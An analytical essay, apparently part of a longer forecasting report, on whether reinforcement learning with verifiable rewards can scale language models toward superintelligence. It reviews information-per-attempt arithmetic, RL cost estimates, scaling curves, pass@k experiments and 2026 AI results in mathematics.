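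Ord and Patel have both argued that RL is bound to be expensive because a model gets so little information from each attempt. In pretraining, the model learns the right answer at every token. If it had given the actual next token a probability of q, seeing that token conveys −log₂ q bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of one half and 2 bits for a quarter. In RL with a pass-or-fail grader, the model may write thousands of tokens and then receive a single grade. If its success rate is p, the grade conveys on average

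H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

At a success rate of 50%, the formula gives exactly 1 bit, the most a pass-or-fail grade can provide on average. At 0.1%, the first term is about 0.0100 and the second about 0.0014, for a total of about 0.011 bits. The model nearly always fails, so another failure provides almost no information. A success would provide a lot, but happens only about once in a thousand attempts. A model that succeeds 99.9% of the time gets just as little information per attempt.

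Suppose each attempt is 10,000 tokens long:

| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Attempts per bit | Tokens written per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 2.1 | 21,000 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 12 | 120,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 88 | 880,000 |

If pretraining yields about 1 bit of information per token, RL yields at most a ten-thousandth as much from text of the same length. Ord gives a similar figure, with RL yielding less than a ten-thousandth as much information as pretraining for the same computation.

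Reinforcement learning gave R1-Zero far less information per unit of computation than pretraining did, but this may matter little. The model wrote about 5.3 million answers, so the grades for correctness provided at most 5.3 million bits, or about 660 kilobytes. At 1 bit per token, pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens provided 1.85 terabytes, which is 2.8 million times as much information for about 27 times the computation. Reinforcement learning still raised the model's AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%.

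One explanation is that the bits from RL are more relevant to solving problems. Much of what a model learns from a web page is incidental, such as the name of the town where an event took place, while a grade indicates whether a way of solving a problem worked. A few such bits can change how the model approaches later problems.

Developers can also get more bits from each attempt by choosing tasks of suitable difficulty. The companies that Barber and Denain heard from were content with a success rate of 2–3%, which yields 0.14 to 0.19 bits per attempt, and the yield rises as the model improves. A better base model starts with a higher yield because it succeeds more often. More detailed grades can also provide more bits. A rubric with eight equally likely scores provides 3 bits per attempt, although noise in the grading reduces this.

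These replies are convincing for abilities that the base model already has in some form, because selecting among its existing approaches takes little information. Building an ability from almost nothing might take far more, and then the low information yield would be a serious obstacle. The yield per token is even lower for long tasks. A research project that takes 10 million tokens and ends in one grade yields a thousandth as much information per token as a 10,000-token mathematics problem with the same success rate, unless developers can grade some of the work along the way.

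### Ord's estimate of the cost

In October 2025, Ord used the few charts that companies had published to estimate how much compute further gains from RL would take. His main source was OpenAI's announcement of o1, which included two graphs of accuracy on AIME problems, one against RL compute and the other against inference compute. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but each graph covered about a hundredfold increase.

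A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Since each tenfold increase in RL compute raised accuracy about half as much, Ord concluded that going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much RL compute. He checked this against a graph from the launch of o3, in which accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold. As a rule of thumb, a tenfold increase in RL compute raised accuracy about as much as letting the model think three times as long.

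Ord then compared RL with pretraining, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much compute as the last. Earlier estimates had found that about 1,000 times as much inference compute gives the same gain as one such step. Ord doubled the exponent again, from 10³ to 10⁶, and estimated that matching the step with RL would take 1,000,000 times as much RL compute.

Companies could still afford RL because they had started with so little of it. Suppose pretraining costs 100 units and RL grows tenfold at a time:

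| RL cost | Total training cost | Increase in total from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | – |
| 10 | 110 | 1.09-fold |
| 100 | 200 | 1.8-fold |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 5.5-fold |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 9.2-fold |

The first tenfold increases in RL compute add little to the total cost of training, but once RL costs as much as pretraining, further increases raise the total almost proportionally. Ord thought the leading companies were close to that point. He expected that one more tenfold increase might bring another jump in reasoning ability, but that RL could no longer be scaled cheaply after that. For xAI, a millionfold increase would mean replacing each of the 200,000 GPUs that trained Grok 4 with five data centers the size of the one that housed them.

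The estimate is rough because it depends mainly on one mathematics test and one company's models, and the figure of a million comes from multiplying several approximate conversions. If a GPT-sized step were equivalent to 100 times as much inference compute rather than 1,000 times, the same method would give 10,000 times as much RL instead of a million. If it were equivalent to 10,000 times as much, the answer would be 100 million. His calculation also estimates the compute needed for the kind of RL OpenAI was doing in 2024 and early 2025, on the base models it had then.

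Models have improved a great deal since then. On AECI, o3 scored 149, while GPT-6.2 Astra scores 176.4 and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 179.4. This counts against Ord's expectation that progress from training would slow, but not necessarily against his cost estimates. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models on a budget too small for millionfold increases in compute, so it must have found other ways to improve them.

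### RL curves and their ceilings

Khatri and colleagues measured RL scaling directly, in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most used a model with 8 billion weights and a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, with 1,000 held back for testing. The researchers found that accuracy follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R is the success rate after training with compute C, and R₀ is the rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the rate approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B determines how steep the curve is.

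Suppose a model starts at 21%, has a ceiling of 61% and has a B of 1. It reaches 41% at C_mid, about 57% with ten times as much compute and just under 61% with a hundred times as much. The first tenfold increase after the midpoint adds 16 points, the next adds 3, and any later increase adds less than half a point. Ord's straight lines are compatible with this because, as he noted, the middle of an S-curve is nearly straight. But extending the lines would overestimate what the same training run could eventually achieve.

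Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, and the second half closely followed the extrapolation. Their best recipe had a ceiling of 0.61. Most design choices, such as how to normalize the advantages, mainly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling, but a few moved the ceiling itself. For example, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61.

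Every recipe in the study had a ceiling, as doubters can point out, but the formula applies only to a fixed model and fixed training data. The run also went through the same problems many times, so it is unsurprising that more training eventually stopped helping. A larger model in the same study overtook the 8-billion-weight model with a sixth of the RL compute, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated). Adding new environments changes the training data, so the fitted ceiling doesn't apply then either. The study does rule out getting to superintelligence by running one fixed recipe on one fixed set of problems for longer.

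*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Berkeley, suggests why the curves have this shape. It models RL as a process that changes how often a language model picks each of its reasoning strategies. In this model, training produces rapid gains at first by shifting probability towards the strategies that work, then slows as there is less probability left to shift. The researchers prove that, under simplifying assumptions, both an S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute can approximate part of this process. When they fitted such curves to their own runs, the predictions were more reliable for some training mixtures and subjects than for others. This is a reason to be cautious about extrapolating from mathematics to other work, even when the mathematics curve is very smooth.

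### The cost of thinking for longer

If more RL becomes too expensive, companies can let models think for longer. Ord found that most of the gain from the first reasoning models came this way. RL made them somewhat better when the length of their answers was held fixed, but it mainly enabled them to make good use of chains of reasoning about 30 times as long. This matters for forecasts because a company pays for training once but for inference every time someone uses the model.

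In January 2026, the podcast host Rob Wiblin suggested that longer thinking might account for more than half of the gains of 2025, and that AI was on the way to costing more than the people it would replace. He partly withdrew the argument that July, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, after Redwood Research, an AI safety group, analyzed METR's time-horizon tests. It found that models completed tasks for about 3% of what a human would cost, and that this share stayed about the same as the tasks got longer.

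If a skilled programmer costs $100 an hour and a model costs 3% as much for the same work, the model would complete a one-hour task for $3 and a 20-hour task for $60. The longer task costs 20 times as much whether the model or the programmer does it. Models now produce hundreds or thousands of times as much reasoning as they did several years ago, mainly because people give them bigger tasks. They also now produce more reasoning for the same task, but the price of each token has fallen. Wiblin concluded that inference costs probably won't be a significant constraint for the next few years.

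This finding supports the expectation of further progress, but it doesn't show that longer thinking contributed little. A model might owe most of its new ability to longer thinking and still be cheap, because it started out so much cheaper than a person. The finding also comes from one analysis of one set of tasks, mostly in software, the kind of work companies have trained their models on most heavily.

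A model that costs 3% as much as a person could also be allowed to think about 30 times as long before it became as expensive. Wiblin describes this as a one-time gain, after which progress would continue at its previous pace, and he notes that the returns from longer thinking eventually diminish.

### Does better RL count as algorithmic progress?

Kaplan wrote in his December post that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, and that total training compute has therefore become a poor guide to what a model can do. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any training run above 10^26 operations. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments as well as for training the models they release.

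The invention of RLVR was itself a major piece of algorithmic progress, which usually means any improvement that lets developers reach the same capability with less training compute. Suppose a company adds RL that uses 4% as much compute as pretraining, and the result matches what would otherwise have taken ten times as much pretraining. The company has used about a tenth of the compute, and an economist studying the figures would credit the algorithm. The fix that raised the ceiling in Khatri and colleagues' experiments counts for the same reason. Running the same RL for longer doesn't count. New environments are a borderline case, because they are a kind of data, and the work of building them isn't included in the training compute.

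Kaplan's claim is therefore compatible with a large role for RL. In his own example of the three Sonnet models, scores rose while pretraining stayed the same. But part of the recent fall in pretraining loss must also come from better algorithms, and he doesn't say how much of the progress came from pretraining and how much from RL.

Estimates of the pace of algorithmic progress vary partly because some include RL and others don't. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) compares its own estimate with an earlier study of pretraining, which found that the compute needed for a given capability fell about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023. MIRI's analysis of models from 2023 to 2025, which includes the later stages of training, found that it fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year. The gap doesn't measure RL's contribution, because the periods and methods differ and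 the higher figure is for models catching up with a level that others had already reached. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* estimated algorithmic progress at about sixfold a year for frontier models.

If RL became six times as efficient each year, the cost of Ord's millionfold increase would fall to today's level in a little under eight years. At 60-fold a year, it would take less than three and a half. These rates describe training as a whole, however, and may not apply to RL or last. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* credits much of the past improvement to a few discoveries, such as the switch from an older kind of network to the transformer in 2017 and 2018. If RLVR was another such discovery, the gains of 2024 and 2025 include a one-time benefit, and a forecaster who treats them as an annual rate will overestimate future progress.

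## Controlled experiments on what reinforcement learning adds to a base model

Spending more on RL would be a poor route to superintelligence if RL could only make a model more reliable at things it could already do. To test whether it does more, researchers have a model attempt the same problems many times before and after RLVR. Most of these comparisons suggest that it doesn't, but in several experiments from 2025 and 2026, models gained abilities that they didn't detectably have before RL.

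### Pass@k and crossing curves

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The pass@k score on a benchmark is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over all the problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 indicates what share of the problems the model can solve within 256 attempts.

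Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each problem in a test on any given attempt. After RLVR, it has a 60% chance per attempt on 70% of the problems and never solves the rest.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 42% |
| 10 | 10% | 70% |
| 64 | 47% | 70% |
| 128 | 72% | 70% |
| 256 | 92% | 70% |

On a single attempt, the trained model is 42 times as likely as the base model to be right, but the base model catches up at about 120 attempts. After RL, 30% of the problems went from being solved rarely to never, and the trained model solved no problem that the base model couldn't.

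### Base models overtake trained ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found curves like these in real models. For mathematics, they compared open base models with 7 to 32 billion weights with versions that other groups had trained with RLVR. They also tested models trained on programming and on problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the Minerva problem set, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts.

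The researchers also ran RLVR themselves. As training went on, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. Six RL algorithms gave much the same result. On the 2024 AIME, the base model could solve nearly every problem that a trained model could. The base model also assigned a high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that it could have written them itself, although this check covered only two problems.

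Distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger model, gave a different result. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts tested. A network of that size could therefore learn to solve more problems, but the RLVR runs had not produced that improvement.

*What Broke & Why* reports a smaller test. With 64 attempts per problem, the base model solved 20 of 30 problems and the trained model solved 19. The trained model solved none of the 10 that the base model had missed. The team canceled a planned longer run because of this result, but cautioned that the test was small and that it hadn't tried the special methods others use for prolonged RL.

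### Getting the gains without RL

If RL only shifts probability towards answers the base model already favors, a better way of sampling from the base model should have a similar effect. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this with power sampling, which is designed to pick each complete answer in proportion to the fourth power of its original probability, so an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

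Developers already lower a model's temperature to make likely tokens more likely, one token at a time. Power sampling also takes the rest of the answer into account. Suppose an answer can start in two ways. Start A has a 40% chance and leads to one ending, while start B has a 60% chance and leads to three endings with a 20% chance each. Squaring the chances of the starts favors B, by 0.36 to 0.16. Squaring the chances of the complete answers favors A, by 0.16 to a total of 0.12, because B's 60% is split among three less likely answers.

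No one can calculate the probability of every possible answer, so the method revises a draft repeatedly. The model writes a passage, picks a random point in it and rewrites everything from there. The chance that the new version replaces the old one depends on the probability the model assigns to each. After ten such revisions, the model extends the answer and starts revising again. The method doesn't need a grader or further training, but it uses about nine times as many tokens as writing one answer.

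The results for one 7-billion-weight model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, were:

| Method | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| RL on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On mathematics, lowering the temperature alone recovered two thirds of RL's gain, and power sampling recovered 87% of it. But this RL run was modest, lengthening the average answer only from 600 to 671 tokens, whereas R1-Zero learned to reason at much greater length. Karan and Du also report that power sampling beat RL by 59.8 points on programming with a third model, Phi-3.5-mini. That comparison means little, because the RL run had barely changed the model's mathematics score and had lowered its programming score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

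In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) sorted the sentences in a thinking model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or backtracking. For each category, they found a direction in the base model's activations that made it write that kind of sentence. They then let the base model solve problems, and used the thinking model's activations to decide when to push it in one of these directions. They did this on only about 5–12% of tokens.

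Steering the base model recovered about 76% of the gap between it and the trained model for four RL-trained models of 0.5 to 32 billion weights. If a base model scored 40% and the trained model 80%, the steered base model would score about 70%. For four distilled models, steering recovered an average of 11% of the gap. The researchers conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, while distillation teaches it new ones.

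That fits the findings of Yue and colleagues. But knowing when to check a result or give up on an approach is much of what makes a person good at mathematics. In this experiment, that knowledge came from the RL-trained model, which had to run alongside the base model to identify where to intervene. So the result shows that RL didn't have to teach the individual steps, but it doesn't show that the base model could have reasoned as well without RL.

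Other studies of models' internals disagree. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RLVR changed a model's outputs without changing how it represents arithmetic errors internally. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end, and interpreted them as reasoning behaviors that RL built from scratch.

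### Longer training

Byrnes's critics cite a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues as evidence that RLVR can create abilities. They most likely mean ProRL, in which a group at Nvidia argued that RL expands what a model can solve if the training goes on long enough. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), from the same group, describes this kind of training on a model of 1.5 billion weights that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The training took about 16,000 GPU-hours and used 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions.

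Long RL runs tend to stall because the model's answers become too alike, which leaves the algorithm with little to compare. The penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model also eventually blocks further change. The Nvidia group replaced the reference copy with a recent version of the model whenever progress stopped. Pass@1 rose by 14.7 points on mathematics, 13.9 on programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. These are large gains, but a rise in pass@1 alone doesn't show whether the model gained a new ability or became more reliable at something it could already do.

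Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, made that distinction by testing two ProRL models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. Four ProRL researchers took part, so the study was not a hostile review. Out of about 3,400 questions, the second ProRL model solved 48 that the starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved. On a graph-coloring puzzle, RL raised pass@1 from 12% to 96%, yet both models reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, RL raised pass@1 from 4% to 28%, but at 1,024 attempts the starting model reached 40% and the ProRL model 30%. On three other puzzles, the ProRL model still scored higher at the largest number of attempts tested.

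Some of these changes are due to chance. If a model has a 1 in 4,096 chance of solving a question on each attempt, it will succeed at least once in 4,096 attempts only 63% of the time, so two tests of the same model would often give different results. But chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, and there were nearly four times as many losses.

So prolonged RL added a few abilities and removed more, at least by this measure. More training may not fix this. When Wu and colleagues followed another RL run for 300 steps, pass@256 on a set of olympiad problems fell from 88.0% to 79.7%, and most of the decline came after the halfway point.

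### Tasks on which the model always fails

The most direct test uses tasks that the base model fails no matter how many attempts it gets. Ordinary RLVR has no successful attempts to reinforce on such tasks, and the review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a formal proof that no algorithm of this kind can make progress on them.

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, got around this by changing the reward. They adapted *Manufactoria*, a computer game about building factories that sort robots, into puzzles in a programming language they invented. The language was too new to be in any model's training data, so the model had to learn it from a description in the prompt. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with 4 billion weights, solved none of the problems in one family in 128 attempts, and ordinary RLVR did not improve its performance.

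The researchers then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. The model began to improve but soon stalled, with complete solutions still extremely rare, so the researchers went back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded. Then the success rate rose sharply, and the model eventually solved the whole family of problems.

The original model had no successes in 128 attempts at each of 100 test problems, so its average success rate was probably below 0.03%, or less than one success per 3,000 attempts. RL could have made an existing ability more reliable rather than added a new one, but at such a low success rate the distinction hardly matters.

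This is the best evidence that RL can create an ability, but the result depended on how the researchers set up the training. On a harder family of puzzles, the success rate stayed at zero even with partial credit. Practice on an intermediate family could replace partial credit when those puzzles also involved matching patterns, but not when they involved comparing numbers, even though the two intermediate families were about equally difficult.

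In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) combined RL with fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions. They first measured which mathematics problems each of five models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, could solve in 256 attempts. For each model, they chose 20 problems near the edge of its ability, half of them just beyond it, and fine-tuned the model on the teacher's solutions before continuing with RL. They did this three times. Pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the original models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

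Developers can easily collect a few dozen demonstrations, so this result is encouraging for them. It is weaker as evidence about superintelligence, because the new ideas came from the teacher. Human experts could fill that role for many skills, but only ones that people already have.

### Combining skills

A model may also gain abilities by combining those it has. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* that making single steps more reliable can be enough for this. If a problem takes five steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time, it solves the problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If RL raises each step to 70%, the probability becomes 0.7⁵, or about 17%. RL would then have made a seemingly impossible problem solvable by improving only steps the model could already do.

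They tested this with invented algebraic systems, including one based on knitting instructions and another on a cipher machine. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models only on single operations, then asked for chains of two to five. Of the chains that a model had never solved in 128 attempts before training, 22.6% became solvable at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of 60%. Some of these may already have been solvable. A problem with a 0.24% success rate has only about a 27% chance of being solved at least once in 128 attempts, so most such problems would show no successes.

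The effect is larger for longer tasks. Raising reliability per step from 95% to 99% raises a model's completion rate on a 50-step task from 8% to 61%. Higher reliability per step can also make the next round of RL practical. A model that gets each step of a 20-step task right 60% of the time will complete the task about once in 27,000 attempts, too rarely for RLVR to be practical. If training on the single steps raises their reliability to 80%, the model will succeed about once in 87 attempts, and RLVR can then work on the whole task. These figures are only illustrative, because real steps aren't independent and a model may notice and correct its mistakes.

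This assumes that the model already knows how to combine the steps, and experiments disagree about whether RL can teach that as well:

- *Select and Improve* (2026) fine-tuned a model on arithmetic sub-problems and then used RL on chains of three to five. RL worked well if the fine-tuning had included some two-part chains. Without them it produced no improvement, although the model could do each part.
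- *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025) pretrained models on two operations but never on their combination. They scored 0% on the combination, and RL didn't help. Including a modest share of combined examples in pretraining was enough for RL to work.
- *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) trained models only on chains of three operations and tested them on chains of two to eight. On new combinations, models with RL scored about 40 points higher on average than models with fine-tuning alone.
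- *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models of 4 to 30 billion weights on pairs of linked mathematics problems and tested them on chains of three. The smallest model scored 69% instead of 40%, and the largest 78% instead of 58%.

The results are compatible if RL can extend a model's ability to combine things but can't create it from nothing. This limit matters in a laboratory, where researchers can keep every combination out of the training data. It probably matters less for commercial models, which are trained on trillions of tokens of text in which people combine ideas.

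Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) add in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* that pass@k can miss this kind of learning. They recorded the structure of each solution in Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. RL-trained models solved larger puzzles than those in training, using structures they hadn't practiced.

### Transfer to other work

Even if RL does create abilities, someone who expects it to lead to superintelligence needs them to carry over to tasks that no one trained for. Sun and colleagues measured this with programs that simulate bouncing balls. They trained a model on six basic kinds of simulation and tested it on three kinds of change:

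| Change from the training tasks | Success after RL |
|---|---|
| Harder versions of the same tasks | 50–75% when slightly harder, below 10% at the hardest |
| New combinations, such as gravity in a moving box | 60–70% |
| Tasks that need a different kind of solution | Near zero |

Before RL, the model had failed nearly all the combinations. *OMEGA* (2025), an earlier study of mathematics by some of the same researchers, found weaker transfer to combinations. The researchers suggest that programs are easier to combine because a model can merge two pieces of code, while a mathematics problem may require a new idea to connect the skills. In both studies, RL produced almost no new kinds of solution.

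Transfer to different subjects is harder to interpret. In Karan and Du's experiments, RL on mathematics alone raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's programming score by 21 points and its science score by 12. Lowering the base model's sampling temperature, without any RL, raised the same scores by 18 and 7.5 points, so much of the apparent transfer may come from making the model's output less random. On a test of general helpfulness with no answer key, the gains from RL were small.

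*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, also describes mixed results. In controlled experiments, RL on mathematics preserved or improved several other abilities more reliably than supervised fine-tuning did. But in another study, the reasoning that models learned through RLVR helped much less with general questions than with problems that a program can check. RL can also damage skills close to those it trains. Wang and colleagues found that their Llama and Gemma models got worse at some single operations they had mastered, because the algorithm maximizes the average reward and may reduce performance on a few tasks to improve the rest.

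These results do not support the forecast that training on mathematics and code alone will produce a good manager. Most of the experiments used only one or a few kinds of task, so they do not show whether training on thousands of kinds would transfer better.

### What pass@k can hide

A high pass@k score doesn't always mean that a model can solve the problem. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would get a given problem right at least once 23% of the time in 256 attempts, 64% of the time in 1,024, and almost always in 8,192. A base model with varied answers benefits more from lucky guesses than a trained model that keeps giving the same wrong answer.

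Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind rare successes. Among the hardest grade-school problems that each model solved, the base model reasoned validly at least once on 24 of 25 and the trained model on 23 of 25. On the AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, with one ambiguous case left out. Programming tests are nearly impossible to pass by guessing, and the curves crossed there too. So lucky guesses don't explain the main result, although they could matter more in studies that allow thousands of attempts.

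There is also no natural limit on how many attempts a base model should be allowed. A language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so with unlimited attempts even GPT-2, OpenAI's weak model from 2019, would eventually write a proof of any provable theorem. Saying that a base model "already had" an ability therefore means little without a number of attempts. The claim is informative if the model succeeds within 100 attempts, but if a billion are allowed, it would be true of abilities that nobody would credit the model with.

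A high pass@k is also useful only if someone can recognize the right answer. When a program can check the answers, a base model that succeeds once in 256 attempts is useful, though it takes a lot of compute. But a company that gets 256 business plans from a model, only one of them good, still has to find the good one. For work that is hard to check, making a model reliable is therefore much closer to giving it a new ability.

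Pass@1 can also understate a base model's ability. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a base model, notes that such models often make formatting errors and that their scores depend heavily on the examples in the prompt. Some of RL's improvement in pass@1 may be little more than learning to format answers correctly.

### Small models and short runs

The main weakness of these experiments is that they use small open models. Most have fewer than 10 billion weights and the largest have about 32 billion, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-V3-Base. Wang and colleagues also trained for only 100 steps. Even Nvidia's prolonged run used less than a sixth of the GPU-hours DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, and leading companies have greatly increased their RL since then. No company has published a comparison of a 2026 flagship with its base model at thousands of attempts, so outsiders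 can't tell whether the curves still cross.

Short runs can be misleading. If Sun and colleagues had stopped after 400 steps of their final stage, they would have reported that RL couldn't teach the puzzles. *What Broke & Why* canceled its longer run, which was a sensible business decision but gave up the chance to see a similar late jump in performance. Large runs on many kinds of task may produce more of these jumps, or they may give each hard task too little practice for a jump to happen.

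RL could add more or less to larger models than to smaller ones. Larger models produce more occasional successes for RL to build on, but they also leave fewer problems unsolved on an ordinary benchmark. In the comparisons by Wu and colleagues, the models with 14 billion weights could still solve 99% of their previously solvable problems after RL, but gained very few new ones. The new mathematical results from leading models are hard to explain as rare outputs of a base model, but those models also had better pretraining, tools and far more time to think, so their results don't isolate the effect of RL.

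### Consequences for the first premise

The plateau view's first premise is that there is some ability language models can't acquire through any feasible pretraining and RL. If RLVR only makes existing abilities reliable, adding environments can't take a model beyond what its base model occasionally does. That would rule out the simplest story in which RL alone leads to superintelligence, but it wouldn't establish the premise, because better pretraining could make the base model occasionally succeed at more things. Someone defending the premise would have to argue that no feasible base model will produce the crucial ability even once in many thousands of attempts, and that no combination of its more reliable skills will amount to that ability.

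The experiments indicate that RLVR can sometimes create abilities, and if so, the premise loses this source of support. In every clear success, however, the model needed partial credit, a suitable intermediate task, a teacher's solutions or earlier practice in combining skills to reach its first correct answers. Doubters can still argue that nobody will be able to provide such help for founding a new science, where there is no teacher and it is unclear what deserves partial credit.

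The near-zero scores on tasks that need a new kind of solution are the best experimental support for the premise so far. But they come from models with 4 and 7 billion parameters, and a small model's failure is weak evidence of what a large one can learn. Repeating those tests with several larger models and longer RL runs would be more informative than another comparison of pass@k on competition mathematics.

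## What current models do on tasks that can and cannot be checked

If progress depends on verifiable rewards, leading models should improve fastest on tasks whose answers a computer can check. This broadly happened in 2026. Models proved famous conjectures and did months' worth of programming on their own, but even the best did only slightly better than chance at picking the stronger of two research proposals. There are exceptions, though, and RLVR is only one of several possible causes of this pattern.

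### Mathematics

Answer keys and proof checkers such as Lean give mathematics the best graders of any subject. By mid-2025, models could solve five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They then moved on to unsolved problems.

In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about the unit distance problem, which he posed in 1946. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in a plane that can be exactly one unit apart. For example, four points at the corners of a unit square form four such pairs, but rearranging them into two equilateral triangles with unit sides and one side in common gives five. Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number grows only slightly faster than n.

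In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that was produced with AI. Ott-Heinrich Keller posed the conjecture in 1939 about maps that turn one point into another using only addition and multiplication of the coordinates. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches a tiny region around each point, with a minus sign if it flips the region. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map never squashes a region flat, and Keller conjectured that it then never sends two different points to the same place. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reported that the counterexample has a determinant of −2 everywhere but sends three different points to the same place.

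Such a map is hard to find but easy to check, since anyone can compute the determinant and plug in the three points. Mathematicians had a Lean check by the next morning, but they had no explanation of why such a map exists. The AI had contributed a remarkable object but not a new concept. Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, told Roytburg that one could confirm the result but that "it would be nice to be able to tell a story."

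The division of labor is clearer for the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars for settling whether they can "blow up", meaning that some quantity becomes infinite. According to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had the key idea. The official version of the problem allows an outside force to act on the fluid, and most experts had treated this part of the equations as unimportant. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa saw that such a force might be enough to make the equations blow up.

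Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge spent about a year pursuing this idea with Anthropic's models. In August they proved that the simpler Euler equations, which leave out friction, blow up. OpenAI then used an internal model to extend the result to the full Navier–Stokes equations. Buckmaster says this took a single prompt, sent after OpenAI's researchers had heard about the approach. He was in a dispute with the company over credit, so his account may be one-sided. If it is accurate, the model could carry out a very difficult idea once people had given it the right direction. Mathematicians may also still want an answer without the outside force, which is how many of them usually pose the problem.

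The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of the prime numbers, was proved in November, and thezvi's *AI #196* credits the proof to Claude and Alpöge together. The formal version ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who works on Lean, had told Roytburg in July that AI couldn't yet produce a delicate 150-page proof, because models tend to bridge gaps with plausible filler. That limit lasted at most four months. A proof checker corrects the weakness Buzzard described because it rejects filler.

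The proof shows that language models can solve problems that aren't close to ones people had already solved. It doesn't settle whether they form new concepts, because a 76,000-line proof could rest on a new idea or on an immense combination of old ones, and Lean would accept either. Benson-Tilsen's test was whether mathematicians later adopt the ideas in a proof, which takes more than a few weeks to find out.

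Buzzard also said that machines are "abysmal" at asking questions, and that their questions are boring, obviously true or obviously false. The contrast is informative because proving theorems and asking questions are part of the same subject and draw on the same published literature, but only proofs can be graded reliably. Still, this was one mathematician's impression in July, and models have improved since.

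### METR's time horizons

The best-known measurements for software come from METR. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled programmers to attempt its tasks and records how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and the time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. On the older set of over a hundred tasks, METR considered any result above 16 hours unreliable because too few tasks were that long.

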